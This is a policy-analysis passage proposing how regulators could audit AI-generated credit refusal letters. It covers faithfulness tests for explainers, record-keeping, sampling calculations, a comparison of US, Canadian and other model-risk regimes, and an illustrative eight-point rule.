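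## What an audit should require when explanation and decision come from different systems

A manufacturer can test an explanation in one trial before it sells the device, but a lender writes a new explanation for every refusal, so an auditor has to check both the method that produces the reasons and a sample of the refusal letters. The auditor also has to check the deciding model and the explainer together, because a letter can be false even when each works as designed, for instance if someone updates the model but not the explainer.

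Seven requirements would make such an audit possible. The lender has to give the auditor access to the deciding model, fix its explanation specification before using it, and keep records that allow a rerun. It also has to pass a declared test of faithfulness, check the finished text against the attributions, and accept a comparison with a second explainer. The rule has to state what happens when an explanation fails.

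### Access, specification and records

An auditor who can run the deciding model can catch invented reasons and look for factors missing from the letters. But the auditor needs access to more than the model, because a score is often only one step in the decision. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) gives the example of a lender that automatically approves applicants who score 700 or more, rejects those below 600 and looks further at everyone in between. Suppose an employee rejects an applicant with a score of 640 because of her job, but the letter she receives gives a short credit history as the reason. An auditor with only the model might confirm that a short history lowered her score and conclude that the letter was right. To catch the error, the auditor also needs the lender's other rules and its employees' notes.

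For most checks, the auditor only has to submit files and see the scores, which the lender can arrange on its own computers. This requires staff time and a secure testing system. An auditor who suspects manipulation also needs to see inside the model, which exposes more of the lender's secrets.

Fixing the specification in advance stops the lender from choosing a method after it has seen the reasons each one produces. The specification should cover how the letter is written as well as how the reasons are calculated. If a language model writes the letter, the lender should record the model's version and the prompt. Unless the regulator sets a standard method for the whole sector, it should also require the lender to file the specifications the lender tried and rejected.

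These requirements would limit lenders' flexibility. A lender that finds a better explainer should be able to switch to it after testing it, but only for decisions made after the switch. A lender that retrains its deciding model every month would have to repeat the tests every month, because an explainer that suited the old model may not suit the new one.

Auditors who can rerun a decision and its explanation can catch explanations based on the wrong model or the wrong data. For each refusal, the lender should therefore keep the inputs exactly as the model received them, the versions of the model and the explainer, the attributions and the letter. If software filled in a missing interest rate, the record should mark that figure as an estimate. Better Markets (2026), a US group that campaigns for tighter financial regulation, similarly proposed to Democrats on the House Financial Services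 Committee that lenders keep enough records to reconstruct any individual decision.

Storing the inputs to each decision takes little space. Suppose a lender refuses 100,000 people a year using a model with 652 inputs, as many as the largest models that Blattner and Spiess trained. At eight bytes per input, a year of records would take up about half a gigabyte. Keeping old software working and protecting a large store of personal data are harder. Regulation B already requires lenders to keep applications, the information they used to evaluate them and the stated reasons, usually for 25 months after a consumer refusal. But it doesn't expressly require them to keep a working copy of the model.

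Language models make reruns harder because, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note, their output can vary even when the input stays the same. The lender would therefore have to save the original output and the settings that produced it. If a lender rents a language model and the supplier withdraws it, nobody can rerun the decision. Lenders therefore have a good reason not to let a rented model decide applications unless the supplier agrees to keep each version available.

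### Testing the reasons

A faithfulness test catches an explainer that routinely names the wrong factors. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that no measure of correctness is universally accepted, so the rule has to specify one. For a refusal letter, the tester could reset the named factors to the reference profile's values, measure how far the score falls, and compare that with the largest fall possible from resetting any set of the same number of factors.

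In Shanklin and colleagues' example, the applicant's letter names a late payment and credit checks. Correcting both lowers her log-odds by 5.5, whereas correcting the best pair of factors would lower them by 7. The first reduction is 79 per cent of the second, so the letter would fail an audit with a pass mark of 90 per cent.

The lender should also have to show that every factor it names counted against the applicant. This requirement needs no tolerance for error, and it would have caught the two SHAP tools that ignored the sign of their attributions.

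The test can require a lot of computation. Ten groups of inputs give 210 possible lists of four reasons, which a computer can check quickly, but 652 separate inputs give about 7.5 billion. A lender with that many inputs would have to group them, or search only the likelier lists and risk missing the best one. A lender with few groups could pass every time by using the test itself to choose the reasons. That would be welcome if the measure suits the purpose of the letter, which is another reason for the regulator to choose the measure carefully.

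The finished letter needs its own check, because it can be false even when the attributions are accurate. Pratama and Tseng's three checks cover invented factors, reversed directions and the omission of the largest factor. A fourth should test whether the wording is specific enough for the applicant to find the record it refers to. If the lender uses fixed phrases, it only has to check once that each phrase matches its factor. If a language model writes freely, software has to extract the claims from every letter, and a person should read some of the letters because the software can make mistakes too. Sending a fixed letter whenever the free text fails takes the least work.

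A second explainer can catch a mistake that the first one makes every time, such as relying on the model's scores for impossible records. But disagreement doesn't show which explainer is wrong. In Blattner and Spiess's study, requiring full agreement between even two of the better SHAP tools would have flagged more than half of the complex models' refusals.

When the two explanations disagree, the auditor should test the disputed factor directly by changing it and rerunning the deciding model. She should choose the second explainer herself, and it should work differently from the lender's. If the lender uses attributions, a counterfactual search that can change any input would be a good choice. The lender must not be able to see both results and send the more convenient one. The main drawback is time spent on false alarms.

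### What happens when an explanation fails

Better Markets describes a case in which a monitor had access but little power. Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, reviewed the lending model of the US company Upstart and found "statistically and practically significant" differences in approval rates for Black applicants. Upstart declined to adopt an available model that was less discriminatory. An audit of explanations could end the same way if the rule did not specify the consequences of failing it.

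When a single letter is wrong, the lender should send a corrected one, and an employee with the power to approve the loan should review the application again. If the employee also refuses, the next letter must give the employee's reasons. If 5 per cent of 100,000 letters are wrong and each review takes half an hour, the reviews would take 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work for one person. That workload also gives the lender a reason to get the letters right.

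An explainer that fails its faithfulness test needs a stronger remedy, because every letter it has produced is in doubt. The lender should have a short period to repair or replace it. If the explainer still fails after that, the lender should stop using the original model to refuse people and use a simpler one until it can explain the original properly. The simpler model may wrongly refuse more people, particularly if the lender builds it in a hurry, so lenders that rely on separate explainers should keep a well-tuned interpretable model ready.

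US bank supervisors are moving away from this kind of enforcement. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) have adopted standards meant to focus examiners on material financial risks rather than on process and documentation. A false refusal letter can seriously harm an applicant without posing a material financial risk to the bank.

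### How many letters to check

A lender's software can rerun the arithmetic for every letter. Judging whether the wording misstates a reason takes a person's time, so an auditor will usually have to work from a sample. If *p* is the share of notices that misstate a reason and the auditor draws *n* of them at random, then

$$\Pr(\text{at least one wrong notice in the sample})=1-(1-p)^n$$

If 5 per cent of notices are wrong, an auditor would have to check at least 59 to have a better than 95 per cent chance of finding a wrong one.

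| Notices that misstate a reason | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

An auditor who checks 59 notices and finds nothing wrong can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 5 per cent. But if the lender refused 100,000 people, almost 5,000 of them could still have received a wrong notice. The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every wrong notice she sees. If she recognises only four in five, she needs to check 74 notices instead of 59.

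Sampling is good at catching accidental errors, because a software fault tends to affect many letters and is easy to see when the auditor reruns the explainer or compares the text with the attributions. Once she has found one such letter, the lender can search for all the others with the same fault. A random sample could miss a fault in a rarely used phrase, so she should also draw a few letters that use each phrase.

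A lender that wants to hide something can build the omission into its specification. Every letter will then match its rerun, and checking 59,000 of them would reveal no more than checking 59. The lender could also give false reasons to only a few applicants. If it misled 50 out of 100,000, a sample of 299 would have about a 14 per cent chance of including any of them, and the auditor would still have to recognise the letter as false.

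Part of the audit therefore has to start from the model instead of the letters. The auditor should test some factors that no letter mentions, and compare people the lender refused with similar people it accepted. The lender shouldn't know in advance which factors or files she will choose.

### What existing regimes contain

Bank regulators already have rules and guidance on *model risk*, the risk that a bank will lose money or make bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The main US document is the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued in April 2026. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers traditional statistical models and most machine learning but excludes generative AI and AI agents. It sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies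 won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law.

In November the OCC issued a separate framework for its examiners, mainly for the systems that the April guidance leaves out. OCC (2026) calls these systems "super intelligence", a recent executive order's term for AI. The framework groups sixteen topics, including testing, compliance and outside suppliers, under six headings. It creates no enforceable requirements for banks either, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

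FinRegLab's framework came out of discussions among banks in a working group convened by the OCC. It describes how large banks choose and word reasons, validate models and manage suppliers. Taking part did not commit a bank to any of these practices. The framework doesn't discuss fair lending in depth because federal regulators were changing the fair lending rules while FinRegLab was preparing it.

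Canada's bank regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), finalised its guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compared the 2023 draft with guidelines from Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. They found that only the Canadian draft explicitly expected validation to ensure that the people concerned could understand a model.

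| Regime | Nearest it comes to the seven requirements | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' proposals | Documents that let supervisors assess specific predictions, several explainers, repeated tests, readiness to stop using a model | No named measure of faithfulness or pass mark, no check of letters |
| FinRegLab's framework | Methods for producing reasons, their wording, validation, suppliers' models | Voluntary, so it gives auditors no right of access and lenders no penalty |
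| Federal Reserve and other agencies' guidance | Documentation, validation, critical review by independent experts | No enforceable standards, no test of explanations, no check of letters |
| OCC's framework | Documentation, testing, human review, data governance that includes prompts and outputs | Suggestions only, with no enforceable standard for explanations |
| OSFI's E-23, 2023 draft | Documentation, independent validation, models that the people concerned can understand | No explicit duties towards customers |

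The US documents split up a process that an auditor needs to follow from start to finish. Suppose a national bank scores applicants with boosted trees, calculates attributions with SHAP and has a language model write the letters. The April guidance covers the trees. It arguably covers SHAP too, since it defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. It excludes the language model, which falls under the OCC's examiner framework. If the bank used a fixed table of phrases instead, that table would probably count as a rule-based process, which the April guidance also excludes. In either case, if a letter reversed the direction of a factor, the error would have occurred at a step the April guidance doesn't cover.

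The April guidance is also a poor fit for explanations because it defines model risk by its financial consequences. A bank may lose nothing by sending a letter that gives false reasons for a refusal unless the applicant sues. One of the guidance's main validation methods compares a model's outputs with later outcomes. A bank can do this for defaults among the borrowers it accepted, but no later event reveals the true reason for a refusal. The guidance mentions "interpretability measures" as one way to assess a model's design but doesn't specify any.

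OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), part of the same package of changes, rescinded a 1997 bulletin for examiners on credit scoring models, including its appendix on compliance issues. The agencies also said they would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

Better Markets wants the agencies to bring generative AI and agents back within the guidance. It argues that the agencies excluded these systems because they are new, complex and fast-changing, although earlier US guidance had treated those qualities as increasing a model's risk. The objection is strong where a language model decides on loans or writes the letters, because the bank then has less regulatory guidance for the less predictable system.

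NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group has also criticised the OCC's November framework for not addressing the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. That criticism is slightly overstated. According to Morrison Foerster, the framework recognises that AI can make an outcome harder to explain, lists explainability among the factors that may affect how risky a use is, and confirms that banks' legal duties are unchanged. But the group is right that the framework fails to protect applicants, because it leaves each bank to decide what to do about an outcome it can't explain.

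Better Markets would bar lenders from using any AI system that can't generate specific, accurate and individual reasons, and would make them prove that a system can do so before they use it. SHAP and LIME can generate a specific and individual list of reasons for almost any model, so the ban's effect would depend on how the regulator tested accuracy, and Better Markets doesn't propose a test.

The safeguards that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues attach to their waivers have a different weakness. Third parties would run some of the frequent tests of whether a model's outputs remain consistent, and *circuit breakers* would halt the model automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions. These measures can stop a model that has begun to behave erratically, but they would miss an explainer that gave every applicant the same false reason, because its output would be consistent and would not trip a circuit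 breaker.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that none of the guidelines they reviewed explicitly covers a firm's responsibility to the customers its models affect, which is the gap that matters most to applicants. They think the guidelines should cover it, and suggest simple explanations and channels for complaints. An audit would add a way to check whether those explanations were true.

### Secrets, suppliers and skills

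Lenders will object that access exposes trade secrets. The auditor doesn't need to publish the model or show it to applicants, and EU law already lets authorities and courts see such secrets when someone disputes an explanation. The lender can keep the model on its own computers, and a cryptographic commitment can confirm that the auditor is testing the right version. Anyone who can submit unlimited files could still use the scores to build a copy of the model, so the lender should be able to log the auditor's tests, and the regulator should bar auditors from working for the lender's competitors.

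Small lenders have a better complaint, because they need almost as many notices checked as large lenders do. If 5 per cent of notices are wrong, an auditor must check 59 from a lender that sent 100,000, and 55 from one that sent 400, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding an error. Sharing a sample wouldn't solve this. If ten small lenders shared a sample of 299, each would have about 30 notices checked, and the auditor would have only a 79 per cent chance of finding an error at a given lender with the same error rate.

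Small lenders should not be exempted altogether, since their applicants need accurate letters just as much. It would be fairer to tie the requirements to the method each lender uses. A lender that uses a scorecard can read its reasons from the points table, so it needs neither a faithfulness test for an explainer nor a second explainer. It would still have to record its comparison group, keep its files and check its letters. Lenders that buy the same explanation tool could share the cost of testing it, as long as each one checked its own settings.

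Models bought from suppliers are harder to audit because the lender may not understand them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a UK survey in which half of the firms only partially understood the AI they used because other companies had supplied it. Japan's guidelines accept validation of such models based on the best information available, while those of the United Arab Emirates require a firm to fully understand a supplier's model before treating it as fit for purpose.

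An audit of letters doesn't need a full understanding of the model, but it may need more than the best available information. The lender's contract should let an auditor run the exact version of the model that made each decision, and should forbid the supplier from changing it without notice. A small lender probably couldn't get a large supplier to agree to these terms on its own. If a regulator required them of every lender, a supplier that refused would lose the whole market for credit decisions. Better Markets adds that a lender shouldn't be able to escape its duty to disclose by handing the decision to a supplier.

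Regulators also need people who can do the audits. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that supervisors may struggle to understand even inherently interpretable models, let alone the explainers for complicated ones. In the United States, much of this work would fall to the states. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79 per cent of the country's banks, and that their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk levels for examiners to use.

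A questionnaire can establish whether a bank has a specification, but someone still has to test it. Most of the tests could be routine, since an examiner doesn't need to know how SHAP works to rerun a file and check whether the reasons match those in the letter. A small central team could choose the faithfulness measure, maintain the software and handle suspected manipulation. If outside firms do the work, the regulator should choose them, even if the lender pays, because an auditor who depends on the lender for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

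### A sample rule

The following rule is an illustration that no regulator has adopted, and a regulator would have to test its figures before using them.

1. This rule applies to any lender that refuses credit because of a model's score and takes its reasons from a separate explainer.
2. Before using an explainer, the lender must file its explanation specification and the alternatives it rejected. Any change applies only to later decisions.
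3. For 25 months after each refusal, the lender must be able to reproduce the score, the attributions and the notice.
4. Every reason in a notice must be a factor that the model used and that counted against the applicant. In at least 95 per cent of tested refusals, resetting the named factors to the reference profile's values must lower the score by at least 90 per cent as much as the best list of the same length would.
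5. The lender must check each notice against the attributions before sending it. If the text fails the check, the lender must use fixed wording.
6. Each year, an auditor chosen by the regulator must draw 299 refusals at random, rerun them on the deciding model and compare the reasons with those from a second explainer. The auditor may test any other factor or file.
7. If a notice misstates a reason, the lender must correct it, search for others with the same fault, and have an employee with the power to approve the loan reconsider each affected application.
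8. A lender that fails the test in paragraph 4 has 90 days to pass it. After that, it may not use the model to refuse anyone until it passes, and must use an interpretable model or human decisions instead.
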